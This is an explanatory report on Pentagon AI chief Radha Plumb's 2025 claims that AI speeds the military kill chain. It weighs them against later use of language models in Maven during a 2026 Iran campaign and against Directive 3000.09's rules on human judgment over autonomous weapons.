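# Radha Plumb's claims about generative AI and the military kill chain

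## What did Plumb claim, and what did her office have at the time?

Radha Plumb, an economist, was the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Officer at the end of the Biden administration. She led the Pentagon's adoption of data and artificial intelligence, and the initials CDAO refer to both her title and the office she ran. On 19 January 2025, the day before the administration left office, the technology news site TechCrunch published an interview with her headlined *The Pentagon says AI is speeding up its 'kill chain'*. She said that the military was finding more ways to carry out its kill chain faster, that generative AI could help commanders play through scenarios, and that humans would always have a part in the decision to use force. Generative AI is software that produces text, images or plans, chiefly large language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

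Plumb took the post in April 2024 after more than three years in other Pentagon jobs, according to DefenseScoop's *Radha Plumb*. One of those jobs was the second-ranking post in procurement and logistics, according to her university biography, Perry World House's *Radha Plumb*. Earlier, she had worked at Google, Facebook and the RAND Corporation, and had held senior staff roles at the Department of Energy and the National Security Council. The office was about two years old when she took over. She said it wrote policy, bought data and computing systems for the whole department to share, and funded selected projects to get new tools into use sooner. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that it is now called the Super Intelligence Office, after an executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to replace the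 term "artificial intelligence".

So in January 2025 Plumb was in a very good position to know which tools the department was trying. She had also launched a programme to try more of them less than six weeks before, and it is fair to read her remarks with that in mind.

### The kill chain and the two kinds of AI

A kill chain is the series of steps a military takes to attack a target. The version that Futurism quotes, from a 2023 Mitchell Institute white paper, has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Finding means noticing a possible threat, fixing means establishing where it is, and tracking means following it as it moves. At the target step, staff decide whether to strike and choose the weapon and the aircraft, ship or gun that will deliver it. Engaging means firing, and assessing means checking what the strike did and whether another is necessary.

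AI can enter this chain in two quite different ways, and much of the confusion over Plumb's remarks comes from running them together.

Older military AI mostly detects objects in images. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, does this with drone and satellite footage, and the Brennan Center notes that military leaders have credited it with greatly reducing the time needed to identify and strike targets. Its successor in daily use is the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining sensor data and managing targets. The CDAO website describes it as a platform for "real-time object detection". Generative AI works on language instead. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the military's version of Anthropic's Claude model sat on top of existing software, had no connection to anything that could fire, and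 behaved more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent.

Suppose a mobile missile launcher is parked beside a village road. Detection software marks the launcher in the drone video, gives its coordinates and tracks it when it drives off. When an officer asks how to deal with the launcher, a language model reads the reports on weather, available aircraft and nearby houses, and drafts three courses of action, the military term for the options a commander chooses from. Their errors also differ, since the detector may mistake a fuel lorry for a launcher, while the language model may write a fluent, sensible-looking plan that relies on an aircraft sitting in a hangar with its engine removed.

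### Kill chains in July 2024, generative AI in December

Plumb was talking about kill chains well before the TechCrunch interview, but generative AI was not then the means of speeding them up. On 15 July 2024 she spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, which published the transcript as *AI Transformation at the DOD* (2024). Most of what she said about kill chains concerned Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a project that aims to bring data from sensors on land, at sea, in the air and in space into one usable display. In Afghanistan she had seen staff work without such a display, reading numbers off one computer, then swivelling their chairs to type them into another.

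Her office decided which kill chain it wanted to close, worked out which data systems had to be joined to close it, and tested the software in 90-day cycles with an engineer, a data scientist and a military operator sitting together. The tests were part of a series called the Global Information Dominance Experiments. In the year before the talk, they had concentrated on Indo-Pacific Command, which would fight any war with China. In December 2023 the deputy secretary of defense declared that the project had reached a "minimum viable capability". Plumb explained that, to meet this standard, an operator had to be able to carry a mission all the way to execution with the new system. She added that there were "lots of kill chains and lots of improvements to be made".

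The host asked about generative AI near the end. Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon had set up in August 2023 to study the technology, was still sending Plumb its recommendations. She talked about the guardrails the department would need "as we begin testing and using generative AI", and the computing power and energy it would take. She wanted people to take sensible risks and expected some trials to fail. She did not link the technology to a kill chain in her answer, and the speed she described that day came from joining up data.

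At a Pentagon briefing on 11 December 2024, Plumb closed Task Force Lima and launched the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, a unit inside her office that would run generative AI pilots with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's outpost in Silicon Valley. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon sunsets generative AI task force, launches rapid capabilities cell* reports that the task force had reviewed hundreds of workflows and sorted them into 15 areas. These included office work, such as financial management, and military work, such as command and control, operational planning and intelligence.

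The cell had $100 million, all of it research and testing money. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon launches new generative AI 'cell' with $100M for pilots, experiments* gives the breakdown:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Grants to small and non-traditional companies | $40 million |
| Four pilots of the most advanced models, two for warfighting and two for office work | $35 million |
| "Sandboxes", or test environments, with four cloud providers | $20 million |
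| More generative AI testing in the Global Information Dominance Experiments | $5 million |

If the four pilots shared their money equally, the two for warfighting had about $17.5 million between them, a small sum for the Pentagon. The work was also at an early stage. AFCEA's *DoD Folds Task Force Lima Into a More Permanent AI Cell* reports the steps Plumb set out: test the technology, assess whether it worked and whether people used it, and only then, "if warranted", buy it at scale. When reporters asked when tools would reach the forces, she would not give a date because it depended on how the technology performed. She described her approach as "better brakes make faster trains", meaning that testing a tool well lets the department field it sooner. The level of reliability needed would vary from use to use.

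In January 2025 Plumb described one of the military trials to Defense One, a defence news site. According to the site's *Pentagon to test how generative AI would perform in fight with China*, Indo-Pacific Command would spend the next 90 days testing a prototype on some specific Navy uses. The prototype was built on products from Palantir and Anduril, a maker of drones and military software. The goal was to "try" to reduce the time commanders needed and to widen their "decision space", meaning their room to weigh options before events force a choice. An industry official described the project as less a product than a framework in which companies and commanders would work out together how generative AI might be useful, then adapt or build the tools. The department's earlier pilots with language models had been in military healthcare, logistics and contract writing.

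In the month of the TechCrunch interview, a trial of whether generative AI could save commanders time in a Pacific war was planned but had not begun.

### The TechCrunch interview, sentence by sentence

The article mixes direct quotes from Plumb with the reporter's summary of what she said, and in places the summary is stronger than the quotes.

The article opens with OpenAI and Anthropic and their efforts to sell to the military without letting their models kill people. It then says that AI gives the Pentagon a "significant advantage" in identifying, tracking and assessing threats. Only the two words in quotation marks are certainly Plumb's. The sentence refers to AI in general, and detection software such as Maven had been doing the tasks it names for years. Nothing Plumb is quoted as saying supports the idea that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models supply the advantage, though a reader who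 has just read about those companies will naturally suppose that they do.

In the remark that gave the article its headline, Plumb said the Pentagon was "increasing the ways in which we can speed up the execution of kill chain" so that commanders could respond in time to protect their forces. The quotation, which Futurism reprints in full, does not contain the word "AI", though AI was plainly the subject of the conversation. She claimed only that the number of ways to go faster was growing, and did not say how much faster any strike had become or at which of the six steps.

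The reporter paraphrased Plumb as saying that generative AI "is proving helpful" in the planning and strategizing phases of the kill chain, which would be a result. Her own sentence describes only a possibility: "Playing through different scenarios is something that generative AI can be helpful with." One would expect that wording from a careful official, since the Indo-Pacific trial was still ahead. She said the use she had in mind was helping commanders consider all the tools they have and think creatively about responses and trade-offs when there are threats "that need to be prosecuted", military language for attacking them. This is advice at the target step or before the chain begins, not finding or tracking.

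Futurism soon blurred the difference, reporting that, by Plumb's admission, AI is "primarily used in the planning and strategizing phases" of kill chains. Futurism dropped the word "generative" and added "primarily", which turned a remark about what generative AI might do into a claim about where the military mainly uses AI of any kind.

TechCrunch asked how the Pentagon worked with the companies that make the models, several of which restricted military use. Plumb answered that the department had been "really clear" about what it would and would not use their technology for. She did not list the uses or explicitly say that the companies had agreed to them. Reading her answer as a claim of agreed limits is natural but partly inference.

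In the last exchange, Plumb was asked whether the Pentagon buys or operates fully autonomous weapons, with no human in the loop. She said no and added that "we'll always have humans involved in the decision to employ force", citing both reliability and ethics. She made this promise about the future with a day left in office. The phrase "involved in" covers an officer who approves each strike, but it could also cover one who set the rules for a weapon hours earlier.

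Plumb told TechCrunch that senior leaders made active decisions throughout. She said people imagine that a "gonculator", a made-up machine, spits out a sheet of paper and a human ticks a box, but that this was neither how people and machines worked together nor an effective way to use AI. This commits her to more than having a human involved, since a person who only ticks a box is also involved.

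Her statements since leaving office add little. In October 2025, by then a vice-president at IBM, she again described analysts who swivel between computers and said that AI had helped the Pentagon buy and deliver things faster, which is a claim about purchasing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Fail fast, fight smarter*). In February 2026, on the Wharton business school's podcast *Where AI Works*, she said that she preferred "human on the loop" to "human in the loop". She was discussing office work, and used the phrase for the choice of which steps to hand over and which to keep. For example, she wanted to keep a human check and human accountability in the approval of reimbursements. In debates about weapons her preference would be a notable shift, because "on the loop" usually describes a person who supervises a machine and can stop it, while "in the loop" means that the machine must wait for approval.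 Given the context, it would be unfair to treat her remark as a retreat from what she had said about force.

### Four claims to test

In the interview, Plumb made four claims that can be checked: AI was speeding up the kill chain, generative AI was useful in planning, humans would always be involved in the use of force, and the Pentagon had agreed on clear limits with the AI companies. The best evidence of what information she had is the documents her office released in December 2024, especially the CDAO's four-page *Task Force Lima Executive Summary*.

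The claim about speed is the easiest to believe for AI in general. The data-joining project had carried missions through to execution in experiments, and commanders spoke well of Maven. There was much less evidence for generative AI. Its effect could have been measured by giving the same planning problem to two staffs, one with the model and one without, and timing both. Officers who didn't know which plan was which would then grade them, since a bad plan produced quickly is no gain. Neither Plumb's statements nor her office's December documents contain a figure of this kind, and the Indo-Pacific trial that might have produced one had no reported results yet. The one number she offered at the December briefing was the nine to twelve months it took to build the first working version of the data-sharing system, which measures how fast the Pentagon makes software, not how fast it strikes. As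 far as the public could tell in January 2025, nobody had measured what generative AI did to the kill chain. Large-scale wartime use of military AI came later, including 2,000 targets struck in 96 hours in Iran, a figure that Task & Purpose takes from a sworn Pentagon declaration.

On planning, the task force found "widespread opportunities" in both military and office work, but said that realizing them would take experiment and repeated adjustment. Units had begun pilots and were already having substantial problems, especially when they tried to expand them, and even the most advanced pilots were short of computing power. The task force also named faults in the technology itself: hallucinations (confident false statements), a lack of explainability (users cannot see why the model gave its answer), security vulnerabilities, and limited testing methods.

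All of these bear on the use that Plumb described. A commander playing through scenarios needs to know that the forces in the plan exist and that the predicted enemy response doesn't merely sound plausible. Weak testing makes it hard to say how often a model gets such things wrong. The task force still urged more pilots, with test teams inside them, and told leaders to use generative AI only where it was well suited and where users understood its limits. The phrase "can be helpful" fits that advice much better than "is proving helpful", particularly since the December pilots were, according to Clark's Pentagon news story, *DOD's Chief AI Officer Launches Rapid Capability Cell, Frontier AI Pilots*, the first major effort to deploy leading-edge AI for warfighters' needs in real time. Plumb may have known of good early results in classified work, but she cited none.

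The summary contains no rule on who must approve a strike. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, addresses that question. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is looser than "always" suggests. The faults on the task force's list still matter, because if a model can invent a fact and cannot show its reasoning, the person reading its plan has to catch the error and needs the time and information to do so. Plumb's answer to the gonculator picture assumes that this person has both.

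The fourth claim has the least support in the published record. The task force wanted the most advanced commercial models to be licensed for military use and recommended further work on guidelines and guardrails, but its summary lists no uses that the Pentagon and the companies had jointly ruled out. Not all officials were confident in the department's bargaining power. Plumb told Defense One that her contracts would let the Pentagon replace any layer of its software with a competitor's. In the same article, an unnamed senior defence official was gloomier about a market with few suppliers: "The landscape here is not great for the government in terms of maintaining leverage." That official was worried about companies deciding what warfighters get. Plumb's phrase "really clear" left open whether a company could also decide what the Pentagon may do with its model, and within fourteen months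 that question had become a public dispute.

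## Did generative AI go on to speed up targeting and planning?

Within fourteen months of Plumb's interview, US commanders were using a large language model in a war. It very probably helped their staffs read intelligence and draft plans faster, but it is much less clear whether it also sped up the strikes. The public figures rarely separate the language model's effect from that of the older software around it, and where they do, most of the speedup seems to come from the older software.

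### How language models reached the commands

The cell that Plumb launched kept running pilots, but its official web page, the CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*, gives no results for them. GovConWire's *How DOW's AI Rapid Capabilities Cell Is Accelerating GenAI for Military Missions* (2026) quotes the cell's director, Jonathan Elliott, describing "massive productivity gains" from chat tools that help people at their desks find and summarize information.

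DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to 'cross the Rubicon' on military AI* reports that in the summer of 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Together they could be worth eight times the cell's whole budget. In December the department opened GenAI.mil, a portal that offers commercial models to some three million troops, civilian staff and contractors. About 1.2 million people had used it by February 2026, for tasks such as research, spreadsheets and job descriptions. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called this "a very basic level so far". By June the department was reporting a 1,775 per cent rise in AI use, but Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, notes that fewer than half of its employees used the technology and that the quality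 of the work was still in doubt.

Language models entered military targeting through the Maven Smart System. In November 2024, two months before Plumb's interview with TechCrunch, Palantir announced a partnership to bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Plumb's office paid for Maven's licences and managed its text-based functions, while the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, produced the computer-vision models. When Plumb said in the interview that generative AI could help with scenarios, she may have had Maven in mind as well as her new pilot programmes.

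Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS puts the number at roughly 80,000 in 2026, relying on Palantir's claim that the number of users doubles every six months. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that all the US combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations, now use it.

### What the model does inside Maven

Maven doesn't need a language model to combine data or detect possible targets. In the Iran war, it combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, was already feeding it data from 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search the imagery and draw a yellow box around anything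 that looks like a target, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label.

The language model works on what the detectors and analysts have produced. Users reach it through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, where they can question it in ordinary English, upload documents and build assistants for particular tasks. Sean Batir, a former Maven chief technology officer at the geospatial agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson for her book *Project Maven* that language models can take in thousands of detections, find patterns in them over time, help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and develop courses of action. A Pentagon spokesperson said in Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* that Maven can go through large libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action.

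Once an analyst has confirmed the detection of the missile launcher beside the village road, an officer might ask the model whether the launcher has been there before. The model searches a month of detections and reports, and its output shows that a launcher of this type has come to the same barn on four nights, each time with a fuel lorry. It then drafts two options: strike now, or wait until the launcher has left the village. A recommendation algorithm, which CSIS does not describe as a language model, ranks the aircraft that could carry out the strike. The officer compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, chooses one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result on a drone feed.

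According to a summary by ScatterAI, a senior defence official told MIT Technology Review in March 2026 about generative AI under development that would rank targets by priority and recommend which to strike first. People would keep the final approval.

### Speed and quality in tests

The most striking published result for Maven comes from exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that about 20 people using Maven could match the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. That is a large saving in staff even for a rough comparison, but it sets an exercise against a real war fought with the computers of twenty years earlier, and it measures staffing rather than time. Most of the exercises also took place before Claude was added to Maven, so the saving came mainly from computer vision and from having all the data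 on one screen.

One figure does isolate the effect of language models. An anonymous official at the geospatial agency told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats the figure without explaining how anyone measured it. Even if the figure is right, computer vision accounts for most of the time saved. If a targeting task once took ten hours, computer vision would cut it to one hour, saving nine. The language model would then cut that hour to twelve minutes, saving another 48. The language model's speedup would still matter a great deal to a staff with a long queue of targets, since they could deal with five targets in the time one took with computer vision alone.

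In an Air Force experiment that officers described in September 2025, software matched aircraft and weapons to targets and generated courses of action. It took 10 seconds to generate a course of action, compared with 16 minutes for a human, and it produced more of them. But Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Some, for example, proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. The article does not report how many plans the software produced, what share failed, or whether the software was a language model.

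The software was almost a hundred times faster, but somebody has to check its plans, which reduces the time saved. An officer who spends two minutes on each of eight plans uses up the whole sixteen minutes, but then has eight options instead of one. Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's battle-network programme, wanted to keep the uses narrow at first. In a narrow task, officers still know roughly what the right answer should look like and can question the software's answer.

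### The pace of the strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of what the Pentagon called Operation Epic Fury. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, described the effort as nearly "double the scale" of the "shock and awe" assault on Iraq in 2003.

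Claude was part of this effort. The Washington Post reported that Maven, with Claude inside it, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to a summary in The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal, which listed Claude's uses as intelligence assessments, target identification and "simulating battle scenarios". The last of these is very close to what Plumb had said generative AI could do.

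Defense One (2026) objected to press accounts that treated Claude as the system behind the campaign, because Claude was one part of the larger Maven platform. The distinction matters most for the coordinates, because detection software can already supply them and a language model would normally just pass them on.

Staffs used the language models heavily. Breaking Defense reports that classified use of Maven rose by 89 per cent from one month to the next during the war. The Pentagon also counted use in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. By that measure, peak daily use rose by 4,425 per cent, at one point reaching about 20 billion tokens. The Pentagon declined to give specific examples of what this use produced in Iran. Token counts are a poor guide to that, because they rise whenever an assistant rereads a long document, whether or not its answer is any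 good.

The number of strikes shows no surge of that kind. Cameron Stanley, who now holds Plumb's old post, has given totals of 2,000 targets in 96 hours, which C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) identifies as the first four days, and 13,000 targets in 38 days. Together with the first day's figure, they give a rough picture of the pace:

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
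|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Days 2 to 4 | about 1,000 | about 330 |
| Days 5 to 38 | about 11,000 | about 320 |

The pace on the first day was three times as high as on later days, most likely because planners had prepared the opening target list well in advance, as they usually do for a planned air campaign. But later targets may have been harder to find, because the Iranians had moved or hidden them, and AI may have helped most with those.

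Still, a shortage of targets does not seem to have held the campaign back. In an analysis quoted by The Debrief, Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett write that Central Command claimed to be generating 1,000 targets an hour. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a figure of 5,000 targets in a single day from Manson's book. At about 330 strikes a day, the force would need about two weeks to strike 5,000 targets. A faster language model also does not increase the supply of munitions. According to Defense One, Stanley said in September that the war had revealed a need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks.

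### Stanley's sworn declaration

The official statement that credits generative AI most directly comes from a lawsuit about air pollution. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI under the Clean Air Act, alleging that the company had installed and run 27 gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, without the necessary permits. The turbines power the data centres behind xAI's Grok model. On 15 June the U.S. Department of Justice filed *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), which asked the court to dismiss the case. It attached a sworn declaration in which Stanley called Grok's continued operation a matter of "paramount national security". The government therefore had an interest in making Grok's part in the war look large.

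The Debrief quotes Stanley citing the strikes as an example of how the department uses Grok's government version. But he wrote that "MSS frontier workflows" (MSS is the Maven Smart System) had enabled them. He then called the 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets a testament to the efficiency that Grok had made possible. The Justice Department's lawyers instead wrote in their brief that Grok, working through Maven, "enabled" the strikes. The Debrief went further and wrote that Grok had fired the missiles, which nothing in the quoted passages supports.

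Grok is unlikely to have done much in those four days, given the dates. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported on 23 February, five days before the war, that Claude had until then been the only model available in classified systems. Michael later explained that adding models to classified networks took a lot of work and that he could not simply switch others on. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon raised the number of AI companies authorized for its most secret networks from one to eight on 1 May, more than three weeks after the 38-day air campaign ended. CSIS, also writing after the first four days, says that Anthropic had powered Maven's language tools "to date". Grok was in Maven by June, when Stanley signed his declaration, and may have had some role earlier, but Claude very probably did most of the language-model work in the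 period he describes.

The brief also gives the strikes as an example of Grok features that Stanley said were "found in no other frontier AI model". If Claude did the work, the strikes are not an example of features unique to Grok. C4ISRNET points out that Stanley did not explain how operators used Grok in combat. Neither the brief nor the passages quoted in the press compare the 96 hours with what the same staff could have done without a language model. They also do not show how many of the 2,000 targets were on a list before the war, or how many of the software's suggestions people rejected.

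### How much of the gain came from generative AI?

Angelo (2026), in *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*, quotes Craig Jones, a lecturer on war at Newcastle University, as saying in the first days of the war that the strikes "would have been impossible, or almost impossible" to carry out in that way without AI. He meant AI in general, not generative AI specifically. During the Second World War and Vietnam, he said, it could take up to six months to get from collecting intelligence to a bombing mission. Satellites, guided weapons and digital networks have all shortened that time since.

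The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a closer comparison. By Cooper's account, American forces carried out strikes there at more than half the scale of the Iran strikes, without Maven. That is hard to reconcile with Jones's word "impossible", and with CSIS's statement that 1,000 targets in a day was ten times what the military could do before Maven. Jones's claim is easier to accept if it is about staffing, since targeting without Maven would have required far more people.

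The former commanders who spoke to Task & Purpose thought AI mainly speeds up the analysis of when and where to strike. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalled that his staff left a lot of information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts. Their view fits the evidence better. A language model can read reports that nobody had time for, but it doesn't shorten the time aircraft need to refuel, rearm and reach the target.

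The geospatial official's multipliers also do not show that generative AI added any strikes, even with CSIS's generous baseline. If the limit before Maven was about 100 targets a day, computer vision would have raised it to 1,000 and language models to 5,000. About 1,000 targets were hit on the opening day of the war, which computer vision alone should have allowed. These numbers are too rough to settle the matter.

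Generative AI seems to have saved staff a good deal of time in reading, summarizing and drafting, and probably gave commanders more options. Most of the measurable gain in targeting came from computer vision and from linking data, both of which were under way before Plumb took office.

The Pentagon is now trying to make planning even faster. The headline of Tucker (2026), *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, describes the aim of a project reported on 28 June. Agentic AI is software, usually built on a language model, that carries out a chain of steps from a single request. In Elliott's example, a user asked about the components of a motherboard, and the software identified the hardware, searched the web, retrieved documents and put the data in a spreadsheet. Producing target options "within seconds" would be only a small advance on the Air Force's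 software, which already took ten seconds in 2025 but still produced plans that used infrared weapons in cloud. The department had promised the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects by July 2026. Kane and Chaudhry report that by mid-August it had missed that deadline and said nothing about the projects' progress.

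## Do the Pentagon's rules require a human decision before force is used?

The Pentagon's rules require a person to make a decision before a weapon fires, but that person can decide well in advance and does not have to choose the target. Plumb's promise that humans would always be involved matches the rules only if "involved" includes switching on a weapon that then finds its own targets. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, applies only to weapons, so it probably does not cover the language models she thought could help commanders plan.

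### Three classes of weapon

The directive dates from 2012, but the version in force when Plumb spoke was the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). She must have known it well, because it makes her office responsible for monitoring AI in weapons and advising the secretary of defense on it.

The directive sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target. If an officer picks out a particular missile launcher and fires a missile that steers itself there, the missile is semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. The officer may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a type of tank. If the officer instead sends a drone to destroy any launcher of a certain model, the drone is an autonomous weapon. If an operator can watch the drone and call off its attacks, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

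| Class | What the person does | Approval by senior officials |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the target or the specific group | Not required |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Activates the weapon, watches it and can stop it | Required, except for some defensive uses against equipment |
| Autonomous without supervision | Activates the weapon | Required, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force (such as jamming) against equipment |

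The boundaries are less clear in the field. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The commander chose a specific group of tanks, but it is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for them one by one.

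Where the directive requires senior approval, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree before formal development begins. A second review takes place before the weapon is fielded, and the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon will stay within a time frame and area that match the commander's intentions, and that it will break off the attack or ask an operator for input if it can't. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need."

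Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the 2023 update, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

The directive requires that every such weapon allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), this means that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate without a person in the loop.

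The word "appropriate" has no agreed definition. The United States told the United Nations in 2016 that it had left the standard vague on purpose, because the right amount of judgment depends on the setting. This reasoning has some merit, since a crew under missile attack has seconds to decide, while an officer watching a parked launcher may have all night. But such a flexible standard is also very hard to violate. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical and legal concerns about such weapons.

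### The Phalanx gun and Plumb's "No"

The TechCrunch article itself mentions an obvious counterexample to Plumb's "No" on fully autonomous weapons. It reports that Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, wrote on X that the department had been "purchasing and using autonomous weapons systems for decades", citing a CIWS (close-in weapon system) turret as an example. The best-known American CIWS is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships against missiles.

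Once a sailor switches the Phalanx to automatic mode, its radar searches for incoming objects, its software identifies threats, and its gun aims and fires without human approval for each shot. The sailor can still stop it. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers the last two kilometres to the ship in about seven seconds, so if someone had to approve each shot, the gun often couldn't fire in time.

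The directive does not name the Phalanx, but the gun closely fits its definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The gun also closely fits one of the directive's exemptions from senior review, which covers supervised weapons that defend a crewed platform against sudden or massed attacks, as long as the targets are equipment.

Being "in the loop" usually means approving each engagement. In that sense Plumb's answer was wrong, and it would have been wrong for decades. Her answer was right if being "involved" includes ordering the gun switched on, because somebody on the ship decided to use force against whatever missile came next. But then a human is also involved when the drone hunts launchers in the valley, since somebody launched it, and her promise would exclude almost nothing that people worry about.

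She may have meant something in between, using "full autonomy" as the Congressional Research Service does, for weapons that run with the human out of the loop. The Service puts supervised weapons in a separate category, so by its definition the Phalanx is not fully autonomous. Just Security finds no reports that the United States has fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon, though it adds that the Pentagon has never directly confirmed that it hasn't. This reading, which takes her "No" as a statement about what the department was operating in January 2025, is the most charitable and probably the best.

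Plumb presented her answer as a matter of principle, though, and the directive contains no such principle. Three officials can approve an offensive weapon that nobody supervises. People remain in the loop today in large part because the military chooses to use its weapons that way. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said an operator still makes the final decision on each target. The Pentagon could change that practice without modifying the drones.

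Officials still describe the rules as stricter than they are. NOTUS's June 2026 article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes an unnamed defence official as saying that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". But the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator".

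### Software that only advises

The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon system. A language model that ranks targets or drafts courses of action does not fire weapons, so on a plain reading the directive does not cover it.

The directive could arguably cover the model inside Maven if Pentagon lawyers treated Maven and the aircraft it assigns as one weapon system. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that use autonomy to point out possible targets to operators or to prioritize selected targets. The model still would not need senior review, because an officer selects the target. But the directive also calls for technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain, and Plumb's own task force had listed a lack of explainability among the faults of generative AI.

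Lawmakers seem to think the directive leaves such tools out. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon write rules for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, including planning and target development. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would go further and treat the software that fuses data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

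Other rules do apply to these tools. The law of war and the rules of engagement bind the person who orders a strike, whatever software that person used. The Pentagon's AI principles, adopted in 2020, require staff to use appropriate judgment and remain responsible for what AI does. They also call for testing within defined uses and a way to switch a system off. None of the principles specifies who must approve a strike. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog, which found that some Pentagon AI projects, including weapons projects, did not follow the department's own guidelines.

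Congress has ordered a more systematic check. The 2026 defence act requires a standard assessment for AI systems with at least 500 users a year (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*), a threshold Maven would certainly meet. The method is not due until June 2027, and the assessments are not due until January 2028, almost two years after the first strikes on Iran.

### New orders and unfinished laws

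Since Plumb left, the Pentagon's leaders have pushed for speed, while Congress has mostly asked them to report what they are doing. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 called for an "AI-first" force. Basumallik and colleagues quote its statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system does what people intend. Hegseth himself seems to have made no public statement on whether a person must make lethal decisions. The closest statement is the unnamed official's assurance to NOTUS that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", which doesn't specify which decisions are critical.

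Under the 2026 defence act, the Pentagon must now tell the defence committees within 30 days of waiving the directive, in an unclassified notice that gives the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The act gives Congress no veto, and Basumallik and colleagues point out that it doesn't require a new notice if a waiver lasts longer than expected. The notices could still be useful, because the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

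On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that ordered a revised directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promises faster adoption of AI and systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable". A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth that the short deadline raised doubts about whether anyone had analysed the risks to American troops. He also asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire caused by decision-support software's recommendations. Horowitz, who had left the Pentagon, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first and that Congress could help by writing the central role of human judgment into law.

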